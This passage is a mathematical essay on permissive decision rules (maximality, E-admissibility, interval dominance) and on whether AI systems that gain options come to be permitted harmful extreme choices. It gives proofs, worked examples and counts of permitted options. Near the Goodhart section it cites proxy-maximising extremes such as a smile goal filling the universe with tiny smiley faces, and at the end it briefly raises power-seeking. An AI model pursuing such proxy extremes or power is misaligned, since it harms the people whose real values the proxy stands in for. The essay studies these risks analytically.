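# Do permissive decision rules allow more extreme choices as AI systems gain options?

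## Rules that permit several options, and the argument about extremes

A decision rule specifies which of the available options an agent may choose. The usual rule in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence uses one utility function to give each option a number, and selects the option with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, that number is the option's expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Permissive decision rules use a set of utility functions, which may rank different options highest, and allow every option that the set does not rule out.

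Permissive rules come from the study of imprecise probability and social choice. They are appealing for AI because a system that maximises a single, slightly wrong utility function can do great damage, while a system with several functions need not rely on any one of them. But a more capable system has a larger option set, meaning all the actions or plans it can find and carry out at a given moment. The added options may include radical ones, and a single odd utility function is enough to rank a radical option first. Permissive rules might then allow a growing number of harmful extremes, or the larger option set might supply better alternatives that rule those extremes out.

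### Where a set of utility functions comes from

An *admissible* utility function is one that the agent's information or values leave open. An agent may have several because its values are unsettled. For example, a planner who must choose between a wetland and a housing estate may know everything relevant about both and still have no rate at which to trade one for the other. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1999) calls a judgement indeterminate when the agent knowingly leaves several functions open, as the planner might, and imprecise when the agent is committed to one function but cannot work out which. Levi's main subject is probability, but the paper's definitions also cover sets of utility functions.

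Limited evidence about someone else's values has a similar result. Suppose a person picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that an AI system trained on such behaviour cannot tell whether the person preferred Lisbon or found the two cities incommensurable and had to go somewhere. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that the way developers collect data makes this worse. Human annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model and must pick one, even when they cannot compare them. An annotator who cannot compare two answers may choose at random and reverse the choice next time, which makes her look irrational to the system that learns from her.

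Benavoli and colleagues let the system learn several utilities at once. In one demonstration, a simulated person has two hidden utility functions and may keep more than one option from each set on offer. She keeps both of two options worth (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), since each is better on one function. She drops an option worth (7.25, 1.79) because it is worse than the second option on both functions. The system recovers the two functions from 100 choices among 60 options, up to an order-preserving rescaling.

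A set of functions can also represent several people, with one function for each. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists aggregating preferences as one of the problems for methods that rely purely on observed human behaviour. A weighted average of the functions is one way to balance different people's preferences, and an agent with no agreed weights may treat every such average as admissible.

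In each of these cases, the agent may have to choose before its judgement is complete. The economist Amartya Sen calls this "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997).

### Three rules

A choice function is a general way to describe what an agent does with a set of options. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, defines it as a function $C$ that returns, for every finite set of options $A$, a subset $C(A)$ of it. With one utility function, $C(A)$ contains the top-ranked option, or several if they tie. With a set of utility functions, it may contain several options that do not tie. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, take this to mean that the rule rejects the options outside $C(A)$ and the agent's information does not decide among those inside, which is a more cautious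 reading than saying that the agent chooses all of them. An option is *permitted*, in this sense, if the rule does not reject it, and picking one permitted option to act on is a further step.

An option $y$ *dominates* $x$ if $u(y) > u(x)$ for every $u$ in the set $U$ of admissible utility functions. The inequality is strict, so a tie on even one function prevents dominance.

**Maximality** permits every option that no single alternative dominates:

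$$C_M(A) = \{x \in A : \text{no } y \in A \text{ has } u(y) > u(x) \text{ for all } u \in U\}.$$

Levi traces the word "maximal" to Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The statistician Peter Walley introduced the idea to the theory of imprecise probabilities in 1991, and Denœux credits him with the criterion in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019).

**E-admissibility** permits an option only if at least one admissible function ranks it first, ties included:

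$$C_E(A) = \{x \in A : \text{some } u \in U \text{ has } u(x) \geq u(y) \text{ for all } y \in A\}.$$

Levi developed this rule in the 1970s. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) also cites a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

The two formulas differ in the order of "some" and "every". Under E-admissibility, there must be a single function on which $x$ does at least as well as every alternative. Maximality requires only that for every alternative there be some function on which $x$ does at least as well, and the function can differ from one alternative to the next. With only two options, $x$ has just one alternative, so the rules agree.

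**Interval dominance** looks only at the highest and lowest value that each option receives. It rejects an option if its best valuation is below the worst valuation of some alternative:

$$C_I(A) = \{x \in A : \max_{u \in U} u(x) \geq \min_{u \in U} u(y) \text{ for all } y \in A\}.$$

The test is easy to pass because it compares $x$ under the function most favourable to $x$ with $y$ under the function least favourable to $y$, and the two functions can differ. Denœux considers the resulting set too large for that reason. In his example of an investor choosing among four undominated shares, interval dominance keeps all four and maximality keeps two.

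### Four options

Let the admissible functions be $u_1$, $u_2$ and all their weighted averages $w u_1 + (1-w) u_2$, with $w$ anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent has four options.

| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Value at weight $w$ | Lowest to highest | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | $10w$ | 0 to 10 | all three rules |
| b | 0 | 10 | $10 - 10w$ | 0 to 10 | all three rules |
| c | 5 | 4 | $4 + w$ | 4 to 5 | maximality, interval dominance |
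| d | 4.5 | 3 | $3 + 1.5w$ | 3 to 4.5 | interval dominance |

E-admissibility permits options a and b and rejects c and d. Option a ranks first when $w$ is at least one half, and b ranks first when $w$ is at most one half. Both are worth 5 when $w$ is one half, and the better of the two is worth at least 5 at every weight. Option c reaches 5 only at $w = 1$, where a is worth 10, and d never exceeds 4.5, so neither ever ranks first.

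Maximality only requires comparing options on $u_1$ and $u_2$, because an option that is better on both is better on every average of them. Nothing dominates a or b, since each has the highest value on one function. Nothing dominates c either, because a is worth less than c on $u_2$ (0 versus 4), b is worth less on $u_1$ (0 versus 5), and d is worth less on both. Maximality therefore permits a, b and c, and excludes d because c dominates it.

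Interval dominance rules out any option whose best value is below the highest worst-case value among the options, which is c's 4. The best value of d is 4.5, so d is not ruled out, and the rule permits all four options even though c is better than d on every admissible function.

The permitted sets are nested, as Troffaes proves they always are. Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits. If some function ranks $x$ first, no alternative is better than $x$ on that function, so nothing dominates $x$. If the worst value of $y$ is above the best value of $x$, then $y$ is better than $x$ on every function, so any option that interval dominance rejects is dominated. All three rules therefore permit any option that an admissible function ranks first.

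This holds even for a tie. An option worth (10, −5) would tie with option a on $u_1$ and be worse on everything else, and all three rules would permit it. Troffaes avoids such cases by first discarding any option for which some alternative is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

Because the rules are nested, running interval dominance first and then applying a stricter rule to the remaining options can save computation. By Troffaes's count, interval dominance on $n$ options takes $2n$ calculations of a lowest or highest value, while maximality takes $n^2 - n$. For a thousand options, that is 2,000 calculations compared with 999,000.

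### The rejected compromise

E-admissibility rejects c, the only option worth at least 4 under every admissible function, and keeps a and b, either of which may be worth nothing. It also rejects the option with the highest worst-case value in an example from Troffaes, where an agent chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. That option pays 2.35 whatever happens. Maximality permits it, but E-admissibility does not, because at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected payoff, though the margin narrows to 0.05 at one point. Unlike E-admissibility, maximality always permits at least one option with the highest worst-case value.

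Levi thinks the rejection is correct. His own example has two gambles and the choice to do nothing. The first gamble pays 55 dollars if one hypothesis is true and loses 45 if the other is, and the second has the payoffs reversed. Every probability is admissible. At even odds each gamble is worth 5, and at any odds at least one is worth 5 or more, so doing nothing is never best. If the gain is instead 45 and the loss 55, both gambles are worth −5 at even odds, so doing nothing ranks first there and E-admissibility permits it. Maximality permits all three options in both versions. Levi concludes that maximality discards information about the size of the gains and losses, and he compares choosing an option that is best on no admissible function to believing a proposition one has already ruled out. The same change happens in the four-option example if c improves to (6, 5). E-admissibility then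 permits c because at equal weights it is worth 5.5, against 5 for a and b.

The two rules disagree less when the agent can choose by lottery. An agent that can choose a with probability 55% and b with probability 45% has an option worth (5.5, 4.5), which dominates c. If every lottery over the options is also an option, the two rules permit the same options, as both Troffaes and Levi report. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are available, but Levi regards decision problems where they are available as the exception.

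When an AI system learns utilities from choices, it can recover each function only up to a transformation that preserves the order of the options, as Benavoli and colleagues note. Maximality in the four-option example depends only on that order, but E-admissibility over weighted averages also depends on how far apart the values are. If $u_1$ is stretched so that c is worth 9 and d is worth 8, while a and b keep their values, the order is the same but c now comes first at equal weights, 6.5 to 5. Interval dominance is also sensitive to such changes because it compares a value on one function with a value on another, which requires a common scale. If the data do not supply that scale, whether E-admissibility permits c depends partly on the choice of units.

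### Goodhart's law, and two meanings of "extreme"

The worry about extremes comes from an older worry about single targets. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a health service rewards hospitals for short waits in the emergency department, a hospital can meet the target by holding patients outside in ambulances. The waiting time is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people value, and pressure to improve it makes it a less reliable measure of what they value. A utility function that an AI system has learned from human behaviour is also a proxy, and the pressure on it grows with the number of options the system can search.

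*Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes how this could happen with advanced AI systems. Bill Hibbard once proposed giving AI the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the highest-scoring option would be to fill the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. Smaller faces leave room for more smiles, and the goal sets no minimum size. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more generally that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. A weaker system with the same goal might only have options that make people happy in the ordinary way, so the problem would appear only once the system gained new options.

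According to the same article, modest goals do not remove the problem. Suppose a system has to fill a cauldron and accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Pouring in four buckets of water and flooding the room both meet that threshold, so the rule gives no reason to reject the flood.

An option can be extreme without being harmful, though the smiley faces are both. An *extreme option* is one far outside the range of those the agent had before. A vaccination campaign that wipes out a disease is extreme compared with ordinary visits to a clinic, and it is good. A *harmful extreme* is an extreme option that ranks far below ordinary options on at least one admissible function, or on the true values if the admissible set omits them. If an agent has only c and d and then gains a, the new option is worth twice as much as the better old option on $u_1$, but it is worth 0 on $u_2$,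 where the old options are worth 4 and 3. A new option worth (10, 10) would also be extreme, but it would not be harmful on any admissible function. It might still be harmful by the true values if neither function captures them.

### The argument and the opposing claim

The argument that permissive rules allow more harmful extremes as AI systems improve has four premises and a conclusion.

1. As an AI system becomes more capable, its option set grows, and some of the new options are radical.
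2. For some of these radical options, at least one admissible utility function ranks the option first.
3. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit any option that an admissible function ranks first.
4. Some of the radical options that enter in this way are harmful.
5. So, as capability grows, the rules increasingly permit harmful extremes.

The opposing claim is that a system that can find more radical plans can also find more good ones, and that some of these will be better than the harmful extremes on every admissible function. If the agent in the four-option example discovers a plan worth (11, 3), that plan dominates a, so both maximality and E-admissibility reject a. Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative ranks higher on every admissible function, while E-admissibility requires only that some alternative, not necessarily the same one each time,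 ranks higher on each function.

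## What adding options or utility functions does to the permitted set

When an agent gains options, new ones can become permitted and old ones can stop being permitted. When its set of admissible utility functions grows, all permitted options stay permitted and others can become permitted. Both results have short proofs for finite option sets under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance.

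### Rejected options stay rejected

In a story usually credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. The switch violates a condition that Sen labelled alpha. As *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes, other writers call it Chernoff's axiom, after a 1954 paper. A rule satisfies property alpha if an option that it rejects from one set stays rejected in every larger set:

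$$x \in A \subseteq B \text{ and } x \notin C(A) \implies x \notin C(B).$$

All three rules satisfy it. Suppose that a rule rejects $x$ from $A$, and that $B$ contains everything in $A$ and more.

- **Maximality.** Some $y$ in $A$ dominates $x$. That $y$ is also in $B$, and the new options do not change the value of $x$ or $y$, so $y$ still dominates $x$.
- **Interval dominance.** Some $y$ in $A$ has a worst value above the best value of $x$. It is still available in $B$, and both values are the same as before.
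- **E-admissibility.** For every admissible $u$, some option in $A$ is better than $x$ on $u$. All these options are in $B$, so $x$ still ranks first on no function.

So every option permitted in $B$ is either new or was already permitted in $A$. If the rule has excluded a harmful extreme option, discovering more options cannot make it permitted, provided the admissible functions stay the same.

The guarantee covers the permissive rules themselves, and it can fail once an agent adds a way of choosing among permitted options. Levi proposed a tie-break that selects the option with the highest worst-case value among those E-admissibility permits. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* gives a case with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and a safe bet pays 3 either way. E-admissibility permits both, and Levi's tie-break selects the safe bet. The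 case then adds a bet that loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails. At every bias, one of the two risky bets has an expected value of at least 4.2, so E-admissibility rejects the safe bet. The tie-break then selects the first risky bet, which it did not select from the original pair.

Violations of alpha can also favour moderate options. Bradley describes a rule that minimises the largest regret, where regret is an option's shortfall from the best available option on an admissible function. Suppose one bet pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the bet's largest regret is 5 and that of doing nothing is 10, so the rule selects the bet. If the mirror-image bet is added, the largest regret of each bet is 15 and that of doing nothing is still 10. The rule now selects doing nothing, which it had rejected. A rule that satisfies alpha cannot select an option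 from a larger set after rejecting it from a smaller one.

### Every function keeps its first choice

All three rules permit any option that at least one admissible function ranks first, no matter how many options are added. E-admissibility permits such an option by definition, and the other two rules permit everything that E-admissibility permits.

A designer looking for a different rule that avoids this result has few alternatives if the rule must also satisfy alpha and a companion property named after Mark Aizerman. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, describe a variant of Aizerman's condition on which deleting rejected options never turns another rejected option into an acceptable one. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) recounts a 1981 theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski that any rule satisfying both conditions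 is equivalent to taking a set of rankings and collecting the top option of each.

The rankings in the theorem need not come from the admissible utility functions. Maximality satisfies both conditions, and in the four-option example it permits the compromise c = (5, 4) even though no weighted average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ ranks c first. The ranking that explains why c is permitted could be c, a, b, d, which respects the example's only dominance relation, c over d. A designer who wants both conditions can therefore influence which rankings count, but the rule will still permit the top option of each one.

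### A harmful extreme enters and leaves

The four original options were a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10), c = (5, 4) and d = (4.5, 3), where the first number is the option's value on $u_1$. Suppose the agent discovers e = (30, −50), and later f = (31, 2). The permitted sets change as follows.

| Option set | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c, d |
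| a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, e | a, b, e | a, b, c, d, e |
| a, b, c, d, e, f | b, c, f | b, f | a, b, c, d, e, f |

Option e is a harmful extreme, worth three times as much as any earlier option on $u_1$ and far less than all of them on $u_2$. All three rules permit it because $u_1$ ranks it first. With weight $w$ on $u_1$, it is worth $30w - 50(1-w) = 80w - 50$, which equals a's value of $10w$ when $w = 5/7$, so e ranks first whenever $u_1$ has at least about 71% of the weight. Adding e removes no option from the permitted set, because e is worse than every other option on $u_2$ and a and b still rank first at lower weights.

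Option f dominates both e (31 to 30 on $u_1$ and 2 to −50 on $u_2$) and a (31 to 10 and 2 to 0). It does not dominate b, c or d, which are worth 10, 4 and 3 on $u_2$. Maximality therefore permits b, c and f, and still rejects d because c dominates it. With weight $w$ on $u_1$, f is worth $2 + 29w$ and b is worth $10 - 10w$. They are equal at $w = 8/39$, or about 0.21, where both are worth about 7.9 and c is worth 4.2. Option b ranks first below that weight and f ranks first above it, so E-admissibility permits b and f but not c.

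Interval dominance rejects nothing. The highest worst-case value is still c's 4, because f can be worth as little as 2. Every option has a best value above 4, the lowest being d's 4.5. The rule would reject e only if a new option were worth more than 30 on both functions.

Adding f rules out an ordinary option, a, along with the harmful one, but b remains permitted. Bradley gives a nearly identical example, in which adding a bet worth (11, 1) rules out (10, 0) but not (0, 10). With a single utility function, a new option cannot rule out one permitted option and leave another, because all permitted options are tied, so anything better than one is better than all of them.

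Adding extreme options can also remove moderate ones from the permitted set. Suppose (30, −10) and (−10, 30) join the original four options instead of e and f. At every weight, at least one of the new options is worth 10 or more, and a and b each reach 10 only at a weight where a new option is worth 30. E-admissibility, the more selective rule, then permits only the two extreme options, each of which is worth −10 on one function. Maximality permits them too, but it also keeps a, b and c. But a single new option worth (40, 40) would exclude every other option in these examples under all three rules.

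The form of the rules therefore does not determine whether they permit more extreme choices as an agent gains options. Depending on what the agent discovers, the new options can add harmful options to the permitted set, replace harmful ones already there, or remove the moderate alternatives.

### The matching condition

Suppose some admissible function $u$ ranks an extreme option $x$ first. Adding options can remove $x$ from the permitted set only if some new option $y$ has $u(y) > u(x)$. Otherwise $u$ would still rank $x$ first, and all three rules would still permit $x$.

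The agent can therefore rule out e only by finding an option worth more than 30 on $u_1$. An option worth (29.9, 1,000) would not be enough, because e still scores highest on $u_1$, even though the new option is almost as good there and much better on $u_2$. Ruling out e under maximality is harder still, since one new option must beat e on every admissible function.

This is a serious obstacle when the function is a bad proxy. If $u_1$ counts smiles, a plan to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces stays permitted until the system finds a plan that produces more smiles. Finding a plan that makes people happy in the ordinary way cannot remove it from the permitted set, however highly the other functions rank the new plan. And if a plan already produces the largest number of smiles physically possible, no discovery can remove it.

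Even a new option that beats the extreme one may be only a slight improvement. An option worth (30.1, −49.9) dominates e but would leave the agent with almost the same potential loss. Option f is much better, but still worth less on $u_2$ than b, c or d. The opposing claim requires new options that are at least slightly better than the extreme on $u_1$ and much better on $u_2$. How often these appear depends on what options there are to find, not on the decision rules.

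*Combining Two Choice Functions and Enforcing Natural Properties* (Wilson 2020) uses a weaker form of dominance, on which $y$ removes $x$ if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. An option worth (30, 5) would then remove e, because it equals e on $u_1$ and beats it on $u_2$. Property alpha still holds for this version of the rule, but an option that only ties for first place on a function can now be removed.

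### More utility functions, more permitted options

Adding a utility function that ranks e very low does not exclude e, because none of the rules drops a permitted option when functions are added. Suppose $V$ is a larger set of functions that contains all of $U$. If maximality permits $x$ under $U$, then each alternative fails to beat $x$ on some function in $U$, and that function is also in $V$. If E-admissibility permits $x$ because some $u$ in $U$ ranks it first, then $u$ is also in $V$ and still ranks $x$ first. Under interval dominance, additional functions can only raise the best value of $x$ or lower the worst value of an alternative, and either change makes it easier for $x$ to be permitted.

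Decadt and colleagues write E-admissibility as the union of the top options of all the utility functions. Adding a function adds another set to that union, so it cannot remove any option already permitted. Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda (2017), in *Lexicographic choice functions*, call one choice function less informative than another if it never permits fewer options and sometimes permits more. In that sense, extra utility functions can make a permissive rule less informative, but never more.

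Adding a utility function may still help. Suppose an option worth (30, 20) joins the original four. Its lower value is higher than any of theirs, so all three rules permit only the new option. The designers then add a third function, on which the new option is worth −1,000, a, b and c are worth 4, and d is worth 3. All three rules still permit the new option, because $u_1$ ranks it first, but they now also permit a, b and c. The agent can therefore avoid the extreme option, though the rules don't require it to.

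A rule that selects the option with the highest worst-case value would instead choose the newcomer, with a worst value of 20, before the change and c, with a worst value of 4, afterwards. Troffaes points out that more definite beliefs shrink the permitted set under the three permissive rules, whereas a worst-case rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance.

Adding one function can make a rule permit another option. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe three gambles and an infinite set of probability functions. No function in the set ranks the third gamble first. They then add a probability function from the edge of the set, under which all three gambles are worth 0.2. E-admissibility now permits the third gamble because it ties for first, while maximality permits it with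 or without the added function.

Removing utility functions can exclude an extreme option. Suppose the agent choosing among the five options a to e learns that $u_1$ deserves at most 70% of the weight. At that limit, a is worth 7 and e is worth 6, and a's lead grows as the weight falls, so maximality and E-admissibility both reject e. Interval dominance still permits e, because e's best value of 6 is above c's worst value of 4. It would reject e only if the limit fell below 67.5%. To rule out e without finding a better plan, an agent therefore needs evidence against the functions that rank e first, because adding functions that rank it last does not exclude it.

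### Options that arrive one at a time

A system that searches for plans will often find them in sequence, and it may not be able to store every plan it has rejected. With these rules it does not have to. Wilson shows that E-admissibility and the weak-dominance version of maximality satisfy both alpha and Aizerman's condition, which together are equivalent to *path independence*:

$$C(A \cup B) = C\big(C(A) \cup C(B)\big).$$

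The same holds for strict maximality and interval dominance, since both reject options using a transitive relation. The agent can discard rejected plans and reapply the rule to the permitted ones whenever a new plan appears. It ends up with the same permitted set as if all the plans had been available at once, regardless of the order in which they arrived. But it must keep every permitted plan. If the agent had kept only a from the original four options, it would have had only f after f arrived, and would have lost b and c.

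Under maximality, the agent can handle a new plan by comparing it separately with each plan it has kept. Maximality permits an option exactly when it would permit that option in a choice against each alternative alone. De Bock calls a rule with this property binary, and proves that maximality is the only binary rule that meets a set of technical conditions. Interval dominance is also binary but does not meet those conditions.

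E-admissibility is not binary, meaning that pairwise comparisons do not determine which options it permits. Suppose that c arrives first, then a, then b. Against a alone, c ranks first when $4 + w \geq 10w$, or $w \leq 4/9$. Against b alone, c ranks first when $4 + w \geq 10 - 10w$, or $w \geq 6/11$. No weight meets both conditions, so E-admissibility permits c in each pair but rejects it once a and b are both available. An agent that tested new plans only in pairs would keep c by mistake, so it has to check whether each surviving plan ranks first among all of them at some weight. De Bock shows that whenever the agent has more than one admissible probability function, E-admissibility differs on some option set from maximality, which compares options in pairs.

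Bradley counts this behaviour against E-admissibility. It violates a condition that Sen called gamma, which requires that an option permitted in each of two sets also be permitted when the sets are combined. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) recounts Sen's 1971 proof that a choice rule satisfies both alpha and gamma exactly when it chooses the maximal elements of some preference relation. Bradley finds gamma intuitive and prefers maximality partly for that reason. Levi, by contrast, defends rejecting such compromises.

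E-admissibility can reject both moderate and extreme plans that maximality permits. A moderate plan can survive every comparison with a single rival and still be rejected once a second extreme is added. Several new plans can also jointly rule out a harmful extreme that none of them dominates. For example, suppose we add (29, 0) and (31, −60) to the options alongside e. The first is better than e whenever $w$ is below 0.98, and the second is better whenever $w$ is above 0.91, so at least one of them beats e at every weight. E-admissibility therefore rejects e, while maximality keeps it. But both rules permit (31, −60), which is worse than e on $u_2$, because it now scores highest on $u_1$.

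## How many options stay permitted as the option set grows

Predicting the size of the permitted set requires an assumption about the new options, and the simplest is that they are random. Suppose an agent has $n$ options and $k$ utility functions, and each option's score on each function is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so ties never occur. Weighted averages of the $k$ functions may also be admissible, but including them doesn't change which options are maximal.

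### The expected number of undominated options

Let $M(n,k)$ be the expected number of options that maximality permits. With one function only the top option survives, so $M(n,1) = 1$. With more functions, sort the options from best to worst on the last function. Only the $u-1$ options above it can dominate the option in place $u$, and one of them does so if it is also better on the other $k-1$ functions. The chance that none does is $M(u,k-1)/u$, because on those other functions the first $u$ options are all alike in advance. Adding up these chances gives

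$$M(n,k) = \sum_{u=1}^{n} \frac{M(u,k-1)}{u}.$$

Jacobovic and Zuk (2023), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, state the same recursion for the probability that a single option is undominated. For two functions it gives $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$, which is close to $\ln n + 0.58$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. For any fixed $k$ and very large $n$,

$$M(n,k) \approx \frac{(\ln n)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}.$$

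The approximation goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel's *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (1966), where "admissible" means undominated. Jon Bentley and three colleagues also studied the average number of undominated points in 1978, for its use in algorithms. The approximation is accurate only for enormous option sets. For 1,000 options and five functions, it gives 95, while the recursion gives 157. The exact expectations are as follows.

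| Number of options | 2 functions | 3 functions | 5 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 157 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 104 | 1,880 |

In every column, the number of permitted options rises as the option set grows, but their share of the set falls towards zero. With five functions, the share falls from 81% to 16% to 0.2%. With two functions, going from 1,000 options to a million adds only about seven permitted options. These figures are averages, and with two functions the number permitted in a particular set of a million options typically differs from the average of 14.4 by three or four.

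The permitted set grows slowly, but many options enter it and are later removed. Suppose the options arrive one at a time and the agent has two functions. The millionth option has a chance of about 14 in a million of being undominated when it arrives, but the expected size of the permitted set rises by only one in a million at that step. If the millionth option enters, it therefore removes 0.93 earlier ones on average. With $k$ functions, the recursion gives $M(n,k+1)$ as the expected number of options that are undominated on arrival, whether or not they stay so. For two functions and a million options, about 104 enter the permitted set at some time and about 14 are still there at the end.

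In this model, both sides of the dispute over extremes are partly right. New options keep entering the permitted set, but better alternatives keep removing options from it at nearly the same rate.

### When almost nothing is dominated

The number of functions matters much more than the number of options. For 1,000 options, maximality permits 16% of them with five functions, 40% with seven, 54% with eight and 77% with ten.

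Jacobovic and Zuk show that when $n$ and $k$ grow together, the probability that a given option is undominated tends to 1 if the ratio of $k$ to $\ln n$ stays above 1, and to 0 if the ratio stays below 1. On each function, the fraction of all possible options that would beat the given option is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that another option beats it on every function is the product of these $k$ fractions. The average of $-\ln$ of each fraction is 1, so the product is typically about $e^{-k}$. About $n e^{-k}$ of the $n$ alternatives therefore dominate the option, which is a large number when $k$ is well below $\ln n$ and close to zero when $k$ is well above it.

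Above this threshold some options are still dominated, mainly those that are poor on many functions at once. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, find a second threshold at $k = 2\ln n / \ln 2$, or about $2.885 \ln n$, beyond which the whole option set probably contains no dominated option at all. One option beats another on all $k$ functions with probability $1/2^k$, and there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the expected number of dominated options is at most

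$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2^k}.$$

For 1,000 options and 20 functions, this is 0.95, so about one dominated option remains. With 30 functions, it is below 0.001. A million options need about 40 functions to give the same value as 1,000 options with 20.

Ties can raise or lower the thresholds, depending on how dominance is defined. Jacobovic and Zuk count an option as dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every function, even if the two are identical. On that definition, coarse scores make dominance more common. If each function only marks options as good or bad, the first threshold rises from $\ln n$ to at least $2.7 \ln n$. Under strict dominance, the alternative must be better on every function, so good-or-bad scores make dominance less common. An option could then be dominated only if it is marked bad on every function and some alternative is marked good on every function.

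These results matter for AI if greater capability brings new ways for options to differ as well as more options. For example, once a system can launch satellites, its plans can differ in how much debris they leave in orbit, which its earlier plans could not. If each tenfold increase in options brings more than about 2.3 new utility functions, a given option becomes increasingly likely to be permitted. If it brings more than about 6.6, maximality eventually rejects almost nothing, so the alternatives in a larger option set no longer rule out extreme options.

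But a new way for options to differ does not always add a utility function. If the agent's values settle how much orbital debris matters relative to everything else, its existing functions can take debris into account and $k$ stays the same. $k$ grows only when the agent's values leave such a trade-off unsettled. It is unclear how quickly unsettled trade-offs would arise as capability increases. The thresholds also assume that each new function is independent of all the others.

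### Counts for the other two rules

In the example of six bets on a coin from Troffaes, E-admissibility permits three, maximality four and interval dominance five.

With two functions and all their weighted averages, a graph can show the difference between E-admissibility and maximality. Each option is a point, with its score on $u_1$ on the horizontal axis and its score on $u_2$ on the vertical axis. At any given weighting, options with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and a higher average moves the line up and to the right. The last point the line touches is the option that ranks first at that weighting. E-admissibility therefore permits the points on the upper-right side of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) includes the result that, for any number of functions, each corner on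 this side of the hull is the only top option at some weighting.

E-admissibility rejects the compromise c = (5, 4) from the four-option example because it lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Optimisation researchers call such undominated options unsupported, and *ParetoChat* (2026) warns that weighted-sum methods can miss them.

Godrèche and Luck (2024), in *On sequences of convex records in the plane*, collect formulas for the number of corners of the hull and check them against simulations with up to a million points. The hull has about $\frac{8}{3}\ln n$ corners when the points are spread evenly over a square, and about $\sqrt{8\pi \ln n}$ when both scores follow a normal distribution. The E-admissibility rows below cover only the quarter of the hull that faces up and to the right. Their values are a quarter of these totals plus one, because neighbouring quarters share their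 end points.

| Rule, with two functions | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, normal scores | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| E-admissibility, uniform scores | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Maximality, any continuous scores | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Interval dominance, uniform scores | about 55 | about 1,770 |

Interval dominance permits far more options. If scores run from 0 to 1, the highest worst-case value among $n$ options is typically about $0.9/\sqrt{n}$ below 1. The rule permits every option that scores within that distance of 1 on either function, so the number permitted grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $\ln n$.

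The shape of the distribution affects how many options E-admissibility permits, but not how many maximality permits, because maximality depends only on the order of the scores. In one of Godrèche and Luck's cases, the chance of finding a point more than a distance $r$ from the centre falls as $1/r^2$, so a few options lie much further out than the rest. The hull then has six corners on average, no matter how many options there are, and E-admissibility permits about 2.5 of them. But the corners keep changing as options are added, because each new outlier replaces older corners.

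With more functions, the gap between the two rules can widen. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) gives an upper bound on the number of hull corners for uniform scores. The bound grows as $(\ln n)^{k-1}$, the same rate as the number of undominated options. For normal scores, the paper cites a 1970 result by Raynaud in which the exponent is half as large. With five functions and normal scores, the number of options that E-admissibility permits would grow no faster than the square of $\ln n$, while the number that maximality permits grows as the fourth power of $\ln n$. Ilienko and Jin think hull corners may have thresholds like those for undominated options, but corners are harder to analyse.

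### New favourites for old functions

A different count needs no independence between functions. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ options are old, and a given utility function treats all $n$ alike in advance. Each option is then equally likely to be its favourite, so the favourite is a new option with probability

$$1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

If the option set grows from 1,000 to a million, the probability that a function's favourite is a new option is 99.9%, and all three rules permit that favourite. If scores are independent, hardly any of the previously permitted options remain permitted. The expected number of old options that maximality permits falls from 7.5 to 0.014 with two functions, and from 157 to 1.9 with five.

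Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, develop this kind of symmetry argument for AI. They start with a version of Pac-Man that has three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death ranks first in two of them, and a fruit ranks first in the other four. They call such a set of rearrangements an orbit.

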